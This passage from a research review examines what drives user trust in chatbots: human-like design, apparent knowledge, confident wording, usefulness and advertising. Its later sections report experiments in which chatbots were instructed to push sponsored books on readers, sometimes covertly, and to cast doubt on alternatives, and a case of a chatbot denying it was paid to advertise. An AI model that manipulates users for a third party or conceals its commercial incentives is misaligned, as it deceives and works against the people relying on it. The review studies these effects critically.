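Participants also rated the human-like versions as no more intelligent or competent than the plain one. This fits the quiz results, where perceived intelligence was the quality associated with taking advice. If users follow a chatbot mostly because it seems capable, a friendlier name and some emojis probably wouldn't have much effect on whether they take its advice.

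The game is an odd measure of trust in a chatbot's advice, though. The researchers told participants that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points, so anyone who sent it money had to hope it would return some despite having a reason to keep everything. Someone could sensibly send nothing and still trust its advice on cooking, for example.

The differences between countries are less certain than the overall result. In Brazil, human-like design increased participants' reported trust and made them more inclined to use the chatbot again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with human-like design but no added sociability lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may notice more quickly when a human-like machine seems inauthentic because they are more familiar with such machines.

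But each version had only about 100 users per country, so the study could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers also made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of these would be expected to reach statistical significance by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere. The researchers call the country results exploratory, and confirming them would take a larger study in Brazil and Japan.

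### A human-like financial adviser

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* reports an experiment in which 1,256 people, most of them American, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The researchers made eight versions of the chatbot by varying its picture (a computer or a photograph of a man), its name ("bot#156" or "David") and its way of communicating (machine-like or human-like). They then measured participants' cognitive (competent) trust, their affective trust (close to emotional trust) and how risky they thought it was to follow the recommendation.

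The cues had small effects on how human the adviser seemed. On a seven-point scale, communicating in a human way added 0.29 points, the photograph 0.20 and the name 0.01. Neither cognitive nor affective trust differed significantly between the eight versions. Yet participants who saw the adviser as more human-like, whichever version they had used, reported more of both, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust.

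The researchers conclude that the cues affect trust indirectly, through how human the adviser seems. This may be right, but the experiment was too small to test it. In their analysis, each extra point of perceived human-likeness was associated with 0.40 more points of affective trust and 0.22 more points of cognitive trust. Participants rated the most human-like adviser 0.57 points more human-like than the most machine-like one, so it should have gained about 0.23 points of affective trust and 0.12 points of cognitive trust. With around 157 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least roughly 0.36 points in affective trust and 0.28 in cognitive trust, so it could have missed a real effect.

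Perceived human-likeness may not have caused the trust. Participants answered both sets of questions after the chat, so those who liked the adviser or enjoyed the conversation may have given it high scores on both.

The results on risk show two effects pulling in opposite directions:

| Link between perceived human-likeness and perceived risk | Change in risk per extra point of human-likeness |
|---|---|
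| Through cognitive trust (0.218 × −0.320) | −0.07 |
| Apart from cognitive trust | +0.15 |
| Total | +0.08 |

People who found the adviser more human-like had more cognitive trust in it, and people with more cognitive trust saw less risk in its recommendation. The abstract emphasises this indirect effect. But overall, people who found the adviser more human-like thought its recommendation slightly riskier. Depending on the analysis, people with more affective trust either saw slightly more risk or showed no clear difference.

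The link between human-likeness and trust was weaker among participants who knew more about finance. Each extra point of human-likeness went with about 0.25 points more cognitive trust among those who knew little about finance and 0.17 among those who knew a lot. Knowledgeable participants who found the adviser human-like also saw more risk in its recommendation, perhaps because small talk seemed out of place from a financial adviser. Participants rated their own knowledge, so the pattern may partly reflect confidence. Nobody invested any money, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human-like adviser changes what people do.

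### The same people over time

If seeing a chatbot as human-like makes people trust it, a person who comes to see it that way should later trust it more. Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, tested this by surveying users of conversational AI four times, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. They asked whether people saw the AI as a tool or as a social actor, and how credible they found it.

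In each survey, people who saw the AI more as a social actor also found it more credible. Enjoyment and perceived intelligence statistically accounted for part of this link, as did social presence (the sense of being with someone) in the first survey. But when the researchers followed changes within each person, they found no support for these explanations.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Carla sees her chatbot as a colleague and always rates its credibility at about 6 out of 7. Dev sees his as a tool and always rates it at about 4. Comparing the two users shows a link between seeing a chatbot as a colleague and finding it credible. To test whether one leads to the other, researchers have to check whether Carla's credibility rating rises after a period when she sees the chatbot as more of a colleague than usual. Klein and Utz used a model that separates differences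 between people from changes within each person, by subtracting each person's usual level and analysing what remains.

The link seen across people may therefore come from stable differences between them, such as a general enthusiasm for technology. A faster effect could still exist, such as a friendly chat raising trust for an afternoon. The project that included this survey had six measurement points within one year, roughly one every two months, and a survey at that interval would miss such a brief change.

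### Why the experiments disagree

Only five of the 33 studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed concerned anthropomorphism, and the results were mixed. In one experiment, a mismatch between voice and appearance did not affect trust. In another, human-like explanations worked no better than other explanations. In a third, presenting the AI as human-like affected whether people took its advice, but this effect appeared only after the researchers adjusted for perceived competence. The clearest positive result was that people who already used a voice assistant trusted its integrity more if they saw it as more human-like, but the researchers did not vary how human-like it was.

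A review of healthcare research, *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, is more positive. It reports a consensus in the literature that human-like traits improve patients' trust, but it bases this on only four articles. Patients might also value a caring manner more than people who use a chatbot for tasks like spreadsheets.

Some of the disagreement probably arises because researchers make chatbots human-like in different ways. Cohn and colleagues had 1,485 Americans judge a system's answers about cooking, careers, travel, illnesses and medicines. In all four generations tested, people found the system more human-like and its answers more accurate when a voice read the same on-screen words aloud. This human-like cue raised something close to competent trust. In Jonas and Taddicken's *Empathic, humorous, and…trustworthy?*, German listeners rated a voice assistant that talked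 about science as more trustworthy when it expressed empathy, but briefly as less trustworthy when it joked.

Human-like cues can also clash. Jang and colleagues had 193 students complete a scripted session with an AI counsellor that looked either like a machine or like a person, and that revealed nothing about itself, a little, or deep emotions. Students generally rated the human-looking counsellor more highly the more it revealed. They felt closest to the machine-looking one when it revealed a little and less close when it revealed a lot, and trust tended to follow the same pattern. Revealing a lot rather than a little also made the machine-looking counsellor seem less human. Each version was tested on only about 32 students, so these results need repeating. They suggest that people expect a machine to plan and calculate and may be put off when it talks about its fears, so a human touch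 that helps one chatbot could harm another.

Some experiments had little chance of finding an effect on behaviour. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues, 2024), 76 students chatted with a chatbot representing an animal charity. One version called itself Benji and said it had worked at the charity for two years. Benji raised no more money than a version with no name or history, and students tended to view it less favourably. But about 82% of the students gave the full $10 available, so Benji had little room to raise more.

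### Whether human-like design is inherently risky

Many researchers treat human-like design as a danger in itself. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), for example, warns that anthropomorphism increases trust, including misplaced trust, and recommends that designers make it obvious that users are dealing with a bot. These researchers reason that human-like cues suggest abilities and intentions that a chatbot may lack, so any trust based on those cues is unjustified. Others regard human-likeness as an ordinary design choice. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) describes one such proposal, which divides human-likeness into cues of looking, talking, acting and thinking like a human. Designers could then choose the cues that suit a given purpose.

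Schimmelpfennig and colleagues side with the second view. They argue that the risk depends on how a design interacts with culture, and that their results count against blanket restrictions. Their experiment is good evidence against the claim that making a chatbot more human-like always makes people trust it more. It is weaker evidence that such design is safe. It covered short, harmless conversations, and the researchers themselves say that the results might differ for medical or financial advice. (Three of the four work for Google, which sells conversational AI, though they state that the company had no role in the study.)

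An unchanged average could also hide harm to some users. If human-like design made beginners trust a financial chatbot more and experts trust it less, average trust might stay the same even though the people least able to spot a bad recommendation had become more likely to accept it. There is a hint of something like this in the financial-adviser results, where the link between human-likeness and cognitive trust was stronger among people who knew less. Some harms don't require extra trust. *From Fixed to Flexible* points out that criminals can use human-like language for scams, and someone who talks to a chatbot for longer gives it more chances to persuade them.

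The evidence that the effect depends on the task is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it depends on culture, because several separate findings are consistent with it. Feelings seem to matter little when people ask for a country's population, and a chatbot's manner matters more on personal topics. But these findings come from different chatbots, questions and measures. A direct test would have some people ask about recipes and others about their medication, using the same human-like and machine-like chatbots, then record which chatbots' advice they follow.

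Current evidence suggests that banning human names for financial chatbots would be ineffective, though such a ban would be easy to write and enforce. Calling the adviser "David" instead of "bot#156" did not make it seem more human. The way it communicated had the largest effect, but that is much harder to regulate.

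## Perceived knowledge: believing that the chatbot knows

Perceived knowledge is how well informed and capable a user believes a chatbot to be. In Colombatto and colleagues' population quiz, people who considered ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often. This suggests that perceived knowledge may explain how a chatbot's qualities affect its influence, although the finding is only a correlation.

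Perceived knowledge is what a user believes a chatbot knows, which can differ from what it does know. A student may admire a fluent summary of a novel without realising that half the plot is invented. Perceived knowledge also differs from how confident the chatbot sounds, since someone who reads "this is definitely a spider bite" may still think the chatbot is guessing. It is also separate from how much the chatbot knows about the user. A fitness chatbot with a record of someone's knee operation may still give poor advice about knees.

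### What users go by

Users can rarely check what a chatbot knows, so they rely on cues such as fluent writing, detail, confident wording and a stated role like "tax adviser". These cues suggest knowledge because people usually need some expertise to produce them. Someone who can explain capital gains tax without hesitating, for example, has probably studied it. A language model can write fluently and in detail about almost anything, including subjects it gets wrong, so these cues are weaker evidence of knowledge in a chatbot than in a person.

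Past correct answers are better evidence of what a chatbot knows, but users may read too much into them. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on how people generalise from what they have seen. If a friend is fussy about grammar, you might expect her to construct good sentences too. The researchers argue that people form beliefs about language models in the same way.

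However, abilities that go together in people may not go together in models. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* reports on a study that put 13,000 questions to 24 models. The newest models were more than 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, but had trouble with false beliefs that began "I believe that". A user who had seen a model do well on plain statements would have little reason to expect this weakness.

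Users also expect some tasks to suit a machine better than others. In a 2024 experiment reported in *Trust in AI Chatbots*, Ramrath, Scharmann and colleagues showed each participant a recording of ChatGPT doing one task. The task was either objective, such as giving directions, or subjective, such as suggesting a birthday present or writing a poem in the style of Goethe. The 594 people in the analysis rated ChatGPT's expertise at 3.66 out of 5 for the objective tasks and 3.34 for the subjective ones.

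Trust (3.06 and 2.98) and intention to use ChatGPT hardly differed between the two groups. Across all participants, though, those who saw more expertise in ChatGPT also trusted it more (correlation of 0.44). To find out whether perceived knowledge produces trust, researchers have to vary how competent the chatbot is.

### Competence compared with warmth

In an experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, 115 people each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of both competence and warmth, in nine combinations. For the other 57, the chatbot varied in empathy. After every two exchanges, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on a list of qualities, with a single question for trust.

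The table gives the change in ratings when each quality rose from minimal to maximal:

| Rating | More competence | More warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +2.31 | +0.60 |
| Usefulness | +3.02 | +0.53 |
| Human-likeness | No significant effect | +1.31 |
| Perceived competence | +2.97 | +0.40 |
| Perceived warmth | +0.86 | +2.83 |

Competence affected trust and usefulness much more than warmth did, while only warmth made the chatbot seem more human-like. The instructions changed perceived competence and perceived warmth by similar amounts, so competence's larger effect was not due to the researchers varying it more.

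The χ² statistic compares the differences between the minimal, medium and maximal versions with the differences that chance would produce. If a quality had no effect, χ² would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time. In the tests for trust, χ² was 290.27 for competence and 20.25 for warmth, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for either result. In the tests for human-likeness, χ² was 92.14 for warmth but only 2.92 for competence, which chance could easily produce.

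Competence raised trust about four times as much as warmth did, although its χ² value is about 14 times as large. A χ² value grows with the square of the effect and with the number of ratings, so it does not directly measure the size of an effect.

Trust rose by 1.97 points from minimal to medium competence, but by only 0.34 from medium to maximal. The experiment may therefore show mainly that people distrust a chatbot that performs badly. Trust might differ much less between two commercial chatbots that both seem capable.

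The empathy results also suggest that users notice signs of understanding. Trust rose by about half a point and perceived competence by 0.80 when the chatbot showed more understanding of the user's perspective, but neither changed significantly when it appeared to share the user's feelings.

The sample was young, with an average age of 20.67, and many participants came from a university's pool of student volunteers. Older people who have used chatbots at work might judge them differently. The researchers measured trust with a single question, which cannot separate trust in the chatbot's competence from emotional trust, and they did not test whether anyone changed their mind. The competence instructions probably also improved the chatbot's answers, and participants may have been responding to that improvement. To test the effect of an impression alone, a study would have to keep the content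 fixed and change only the wording.

### Confident and hedged wording

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual people difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with the opening words of an AI's response but not the answer itself. Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. They relied most often on plain openings such as "The answer is...", about 65% of the time on strongly worded ones, and less often on hedged ones. People therefore take an answer that expresses no doubt as reliable, even when the chatbot doesn't insist that it is right.

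Hedging may do less to make users cautious in some languages. In one study, bilingual participants relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers often soften statements they are sure of. So a chatbot that hedges more in Japanese, as the models in that study did, may not make its users any more careful.

Confident wording can also make people less likely to notice mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read an AI's explanation of a moral judgement about an illustrated scenario. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a step, contradicted themselves or included invented details. The researchers varied the tone by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations and 40.5% of confident ones. These figures appear to include the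 sound explanations.

Trust hardly changed, at 2.56 out of 7 for the hedged explanations and 2.70 for the confident ones. This fits poorly with the common account, in which a confident tone persuades people by raising their trust. Here, the confident tone seems to have made people scrutinize the explanations less.

People who check a chatbot's answers less carefully could still keep trusting it after a mistake because they don't notice the mistake. Among people who read a flawed explanation, those who noticed an error gave the AI an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations. But the researchers did not control who noticed the error, and part of the difference may be that people who already trusted AI looked less carefully. Participants also had to say whether the explanation contained an error, so people reading casually would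 probably notice fewer errors.

Hedges help users only if they appear on the answers that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this with AI messages that people could accept or reject. When exactly the wrong messages had hedges, people accepted those messages 34% of the time instead of 59%, and acceptance of correct messages did not change significantly. When the AI's own uncertainty determined which messages to hedge, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct messages, and acceptance of those dropped from 87% to 49%. People also accepted errors without a hedge slightly more often (62%, up from 56%), perhaps because they took the lack of a hedge as a sign that the message was correct. These percentages are rough because they are based on a few dozen messages.

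### Overestimated accuracy

A model's confidence is only loosely related to its accuracy, which limits its usefulness as a cue. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models reported an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The gap widened as questions became harder, which is when users most need a warning that an answer may be wrong.

Asking a chatbot whether it is sure may not help much. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave an answer more confidence when researchers presented it as the model's own rather than the user's. The extra confidence did not reflect greater accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a narrow task that involved judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence gave no useful indication of whether the answer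 was right. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so a confident answer indicated which model had produced it more than whether it was correct.

Users also tend to overestimate accuracy. In experiments for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. Their estimates were generally too high. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers matched the explanation's wording to the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer, people's estimates improved.

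These experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5, and deliberately included many questions that the model answered with low confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions. Someone used to a chatbot that is nearly always right would overestimate the models' accuracy on these questions without being especially gullible.

Rathi and colleagues multiply two rates to estimate the chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the user relies on it. In English, 11.26% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, and people relied on strongly worded openings 66.34% of the time, which gives a risk of about 7.5%. In Japanese, where both rates were higher, the risk is about 11.7%. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. That is true when they see only the opening words, but users who see a whole answer will sometimes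 recognise that it is absurd.

### The Knowledge-based Persuasion Model

Instead of starting from the user's impression, one recent theory starts from the information available to the chatbot. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, propose the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model. It applies to chatbots, robots and other "agents" that generate their own messages. An agent's knowledge, in this model, is the information it uses to generate them, whether from training or from instructions. The model divides this into:

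- self-knowledge, about the agent's own role and personality
- user-knowledge, about the person it is talking to
- context-knowledge, about the subject and the situation

This information shapes the agent's messages, which affect what the user thinks of both the messages and the agent. Those attitudes determine how far the user changes their mind or behaviour. Perceived knowledge is part of the user's attitude to the agent, so it comes late in this sequence.

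In 2026, *Knowledge is power?* by Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues tested a simplified version with 113 people and 297 conversations. Participants divided an imaginary budget of time or money between three options, such as kinds of exercise. A chatbot called Charlie then argued for the option they had given the least, and participants could revise their choice. The researchers varied whether Charlie had a persuasive personality, information about the participant, or details of the options.

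The persuasion score was the increase in the promoted option divided by the largest increase possible. Someone who raised flexibility training from two hours to three, out of six, would score (3 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 25%. The average score was 8.6% overall. It was 6.4% when Charlie had only basic instructions, 9.3% with details of the options, 10.3% with the personality and 11.0% with information about the participant.

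Details of the options improved attitudes to Charlie (standardised coefficient 0.329). Better attitudes to Charlie went with better attitudes to its messages (0.874), which went with more persuasion (0.380). Multiplying the three coefficients gives an indirect effect of about 0.11. Information about the participant had an indirect effect of 0.07, and Charlie's personality had no significant indirect effect.

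Participants rated Charlie before they revised their choice, so that decision could not have influenced the ratings, as it could have in the flood experiment. But they had already heard Charlie's arguments, and finding them convincing may have led some participants to rate it more highly. The attitude scale also combined competence with trustworthiness, likeability and other qualities, so it does not measure perceived knowledge separately. The evidence is also fragile, because the overall effect of having details of the options was barely significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers left one questionnaire out of the analysis.

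Information about the user can matter more to a chatbot's persuasiveness than information about the subject. In *Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026), 27 observers rated conversations in which ChatGPT urged a fictional patient to attend physiotherapy. They found ChatGPT more persuasive when the researchers had given it the patient's age and former job, but giving it facts about the benefits of physiotherapy made no significant difference. ChatGPT may already have learned those facts in training. The observers rated only how persuasive the messages seemed, so the study did not test whether the messages would change anyone's behaviour.

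Charlie often sounded informed even without details of the options, making specific arguments in 59.2% of messages, compared with 84.6% when it had the details. Some of the arguments it made without them were false. For example, it recommended smoothies that were not on the menu and quoted growth forecasts for companies that the researchers had made up.

### The same false answer, with and without reasons

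Suppose a teacher asks two chatbots whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. One replies, "Yes." The other replies, "Yes. The wall is more than 20,000 kilometres long, which makes it one of the largest structures ever built." Both are wrong, so neither knows more about this than the other. If the teacher thinks the second chatbot is better informed, the difference is only in her perception.

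Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that she would probably find the longer answer more credible. She could check the wall's length, find it correct and trust the chatbot more. But visibility from the Moon depends on the wall's width, which the answer leaves out. The wall is mostly less than ten metres wide, and seeing it from the Moon would be like seeing a human hair from about three kilometres away. People are bad at spotting such gaps. In Park and colleagues' experiment, they noticed an omission only 39.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a contradiction.

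The reasons also give her something to check. If she asks how wide the wall is, she can work out that the answer is wrong, which she could not do from the bare "Yes". Giving reasons can therefore lower trust in a false answer among people who know enough to find the flaw, and raise it among people who do not.

Even if a detailed answer convinces more people, trust may not be the cause, since facts and figures can also persuade directly. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to measure both how informed users thought the chatbot was and how convincing they found its reasons.

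### Whether it is reasonable to trust apparent knowledge

People who trust a chatbot that seems knowledgeable may not be credulous, because such chatbots often are knowledgeable and nobody can check everything they read. People rely on doctors and encyclopedias for the same reasons.

This argument is right about many everyday uses. Relying on a chatbot can also be sensible for someone who overestimates it. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, some participants faced specialist multiple-choice questions with four options. People without expertise do little better on these than the 25% they would get by guessing, while the models were right on 50% to 55%. Even someone who believed the models were right 80% of the time would have made a good decision by following their answers. That belief would do harm only when there was a better alternative, such as looking up the answer or asking an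 expert.

The argument fails when users apply a chatbot's average accuracy to each of its answers. Imagine a chatbot that gets 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right. A user who asks 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones will get 76 + 10 = 86 correct answers, and might reasonably conclude that the chatbot is right 86% of the time. But if she applies that figure to the hard questions, she will overestimate its accuracy by 36 percentage points. If she then answers more of the easy questions herself and asks the chatbot 20 easy and 80 hard ones, she will get only 19 + 40 = 59 correct answers, although the chatbot has not changed.

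She could avoid this by trusting the chatbot less on hard questions, but she would need a way to recognise them. Confident wording and specific detail are poor guides, for the reasons above. A record of which kinds of answer proved correct would be a better guide, if she ever learns the outcomes. That record would mainly be evidence of the chatbot's ability, though, and not of its benevolence, which Mayer and colleagues also count as a ground for trust.

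## Perceived benefit: usefulness, and whose interest the chatbot serves

Perceived benefit is what a user believes they gain from using a chatbot, such as a quick answer, time saved or some comfort after an argument. It is separate from benevolence, which in Mayer and colleagues' account of trust means wanting to do the truster good. Suppose a free travel chatbot plans a family's week in Lisbon in ten minutes but suggests only hotels that pay its operator a commission. The family has a pleasant holiday and saves several evenings of planning, but may pay €200 more than necessary. If they learned about the commission, they could still find the chatbot useful but would have little reason to think it was acting in their interest.

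### How benefit and trust could raise each other

Benefit raises trust most obviously through good results. If a chatbot drafts a complaint letter that wins someone a refund, that person has evidence that it can write such letters. Saved effort may also raise trust, but it is weaker evidence of ability because wrong answers arrive as quickly as right ones. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* argues that when chatbots reduce effort and answer quickly, people trust them simply because they "work", even when users have no idea how.

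People can appreciate the effort a chatbot saves them and still wonder whose interest it serves. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026) watched seven people search for laptops with a chatbot. Six said they would use or try such an adviser, and four of them mentioned the time or effort it saved. But two of the seven said a commercial version might steer them towards more expensive laptops.

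A sense of fair exchange might ease that worry. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot can see why the company would want to keep her satisfied. Someone who pays nothing may wonder where the money comes from, or may consider a few advertisements a fair trade. Users who understand what the operator gets can learn something about its motives that they couldn't learn from a good answer.

Trust could also raise perceived benefit. A chatbot's answer about a tax deadline saves time only if the user trusts it enough not to look up the date. A user who checks every answer may take longer than if she had never asked the chatbot. The same answers would therefore be more useful to a trusting person than to a wary one.

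### Surveys of usefulness and trust

In *The Impact of Performance Expectancy, Workload, Risk, and Satisfaction on Trust*, Choudhury and Shamszare surveyed 607 American adults who used ChatGPT at least once a month. The survey ran in February and March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, so the results describe early users of a much weaker chatbot than today's. Participants used a scale from 1 to 4 to rate four statements about usefulness, such as that ChatGPT "can reduce my workload", and seven about trust. Usefulness had the strongest link with trust, with a standardised coefficient of 0.60, compared with 0.17 for satisfaction and 0.11 for believing that the benefits outweighed the risks.

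Some of this link comes from the wording of the statements. One trust statement described ChatGPT as competent in providing the guidance the user needs, and one usefulness statement said that it helps the user make informed decisions, so it would be odd to agree with one and reject the other. Average agreement with each of the eleven statements, including those about honesty and protecting private information, was between 3.10 and 3.27. These users therefore rated ChatGPT's integrity about as highly as its usefulness, although few could have had much evidence about its integrity.

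The survey also cannot show whether trust or perceived usefulness came first, because the answers are compatible with either order. Choudhury and Shamszare hypothesised that users expect more of ChatGPT as they trust it more, but their statistical model treats usefulness as the cause and trust as the effect.

This problem affects every cross-sectional survey, which questions each person only once. A third factor may also raise both trust and perceived usefulness. When Kadambi and colleagues made their chatbot more competent, its ratings for both rose. A model that fits the survey answers well doesn't show which one causes the other, because a model with cause and effect reversed may fit just as well. A better test would give a random half of users a chatbot that does more of the work, such as filling in a form as well as explaining it, and check whether they trust its explanations more.

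*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey, treats perceived benefit and trust as separate influences on use. It analysed answers from 1,343 people in the United States and six European countries who had used language models for emotional support, such as help with managing stress. Those who saw more benefit used the models more often for this purpose (standardised coefficient 0.48), as did those who trusted them more (0.35).

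Privacy was indirectly linked with use, mainly through trust. Multiplying the coefficients along each route gives 0.486 × 0.348 = 0.169 through trust and 0.138 × 0.476 = 0.066 through benefit. Human-likeness, which in this survey included empathy, was indirectly linked with use more through benefit (0.125) than through trust (0.053). Users may have valued a human-like manner more as part of the help they were getting than as a reason to trust the chatbot.

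The model has no path between benefit and trust, so it does not test whether either raises the other. But their estimated correlation was high, at about 0.80.

Some groups' use of the models seemed to depend little on trust. Among people without a college degree, the link between trust and use was too weak to distinguish from zero (0.08, compared with 0.56 among people with an undergraduate degree), while the link between benefit and use was especially strong. People aged 45 and over showed a similar pattern. Amat-Lefort and colleagues conclude that these groups "bypass" trust, and worry that this exposes them to harm.

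The analysis behind that conclusion included only people who had already used a language model for support, so it left out anyone who distrusted chatbots too much to try one. The researchers measured how often people used the models, but not whether they followed the advice.

### An experiment with sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when a useful chatbot works for someone other than the user. The study's 2,012 participants were Americans who regularly read e-books. Each browsed a catalogue of 5,495 titles and picked one to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average. People choosing without any influence would pick one about 20% of the time.

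Participants used one of five versions of the shop:

- Search placement: a search engine listed sponsored books first, without saying so.
- Chat placement: a chatbot showed sponsored books first in a row of suggestions but described every book neutrally.
- Chat persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- Persuasion with a label: the chatbot had the same instructions, but participants received a warning beforehand and saw the word "Sponsored" beside the promoted books.
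- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
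|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with a label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the gap between search placement and chat placement could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect. If 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, the persuasive chatbot persuaded about half of the other 80%. The researchers tested five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between them.

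The label may have reduced persuasion slightly, but the difference of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so they could have missed a smaller one. They also tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

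The chatbots promoted sponsored books with superlatives and references to the reader's tastes, and wrote an average of 67 more words about them than about other books. They also raised doubts about the alternatives or described them flatly, but they rarely made up information. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot did more to put them off the alternatives. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, and readers who were already undecided might have prompted them to use more of these tactics.

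Concealment made the chatbots less persuasive, largely because they promoted books less forcefully. They tailored their praise to the reader about half as often and described the other books more fairly. They still persuaded far more people than either version that relied on placement.

Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot, and 14.6% of those who used the covertly persuasive one, reported any bias. Those who did notice bias could usually say which books the chatbot had favoured, so the difficulty was in suspecting bias at all.

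To see whether people valued the books they had chosen, the researchers offered them $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people who had merely given in to pressure would presumably have taken the money more often. The similar rates do suggest that readers liked the sponsored books about as much as the ones other people chose. But books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, and most people in every version preferred a dollar. They may not have cared much which book they got, and people who care little are probably easier to steer.

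The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasive version and by an insignificant 1.2 points in the search version. The researchers call these drops modest. About a third of people had kept their book at first, so a 5-point drop means that roughly one in seven of them changed their minds.

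The main results include no measure of trust, so they do not show whether people followed the chatbot because they trusted it. People who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search engine, but they were no more confident that the book suited them. The experiment also involved a single choice, whereas Ischen and colleagues studied three weeks of lemonade recommendations. The stakes were low, and people may be more careful when choosing a pension.

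### Advertisements woven into answers

In an earlier experiment, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) did ask about trust. They built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers, based on the user's questions. They told 179 Americans that the study concerned the chatbot's personality. Each participant used a version with no advertisements, one with unlabelled advertisements, or one with a "Sponsored" link beneath each answer that contained an advertisement. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5.

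When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, people tended to rate the version with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the version without advertisements. Some mistook product links for references, which made the answers look better sourced. Many noticed brand names but assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it.

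People trusted the chatbot less when they realised it was advertising to them. Twenty-two participants said that the advertisements or brand names had reduced their trust in it, and others called the practice manipulative. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Another asked for help with a cover letter and got one that praised Canva, a design program, and it is hard to see how that served the applicant's interest.

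With only about 30 people per version, the differences in ratings are uncertain. Tang and colleagues also put an advertisement in every answer that was even remotely relevant, and users would find it harder to catch a company that did so less often. Still, the results suggest that an advertisement can make a chatbot seem more helpful, but can lower users' trust once they recognise it as an advertisement.

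### Advertising in ChatGPT

Salvi and colleagues note that major chatbot companies now experimenting with advertising had previously called it "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Tang and colleagues report that by 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were using people's chat histories to personalise advertisements.

In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to American users of ChatGPT's free version and its cheaper "Go" subscription. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, describes them as sponsored links at the bottom of the chat. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the ads had reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion by 31 August, and presents them as a way to keep a free version available. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. The Information's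 *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

These advertisements differ from the ones in the experiments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system chooses the advertisements and another writes the answers. If so, ChatGPT's advertising is closer to the book experiment's chat placement condition, which changed few choices, than to its chat persuasion condition. But users have to trust OpenAI's claim that the systems are separate, because a biased answer would look much like an unbiased one.

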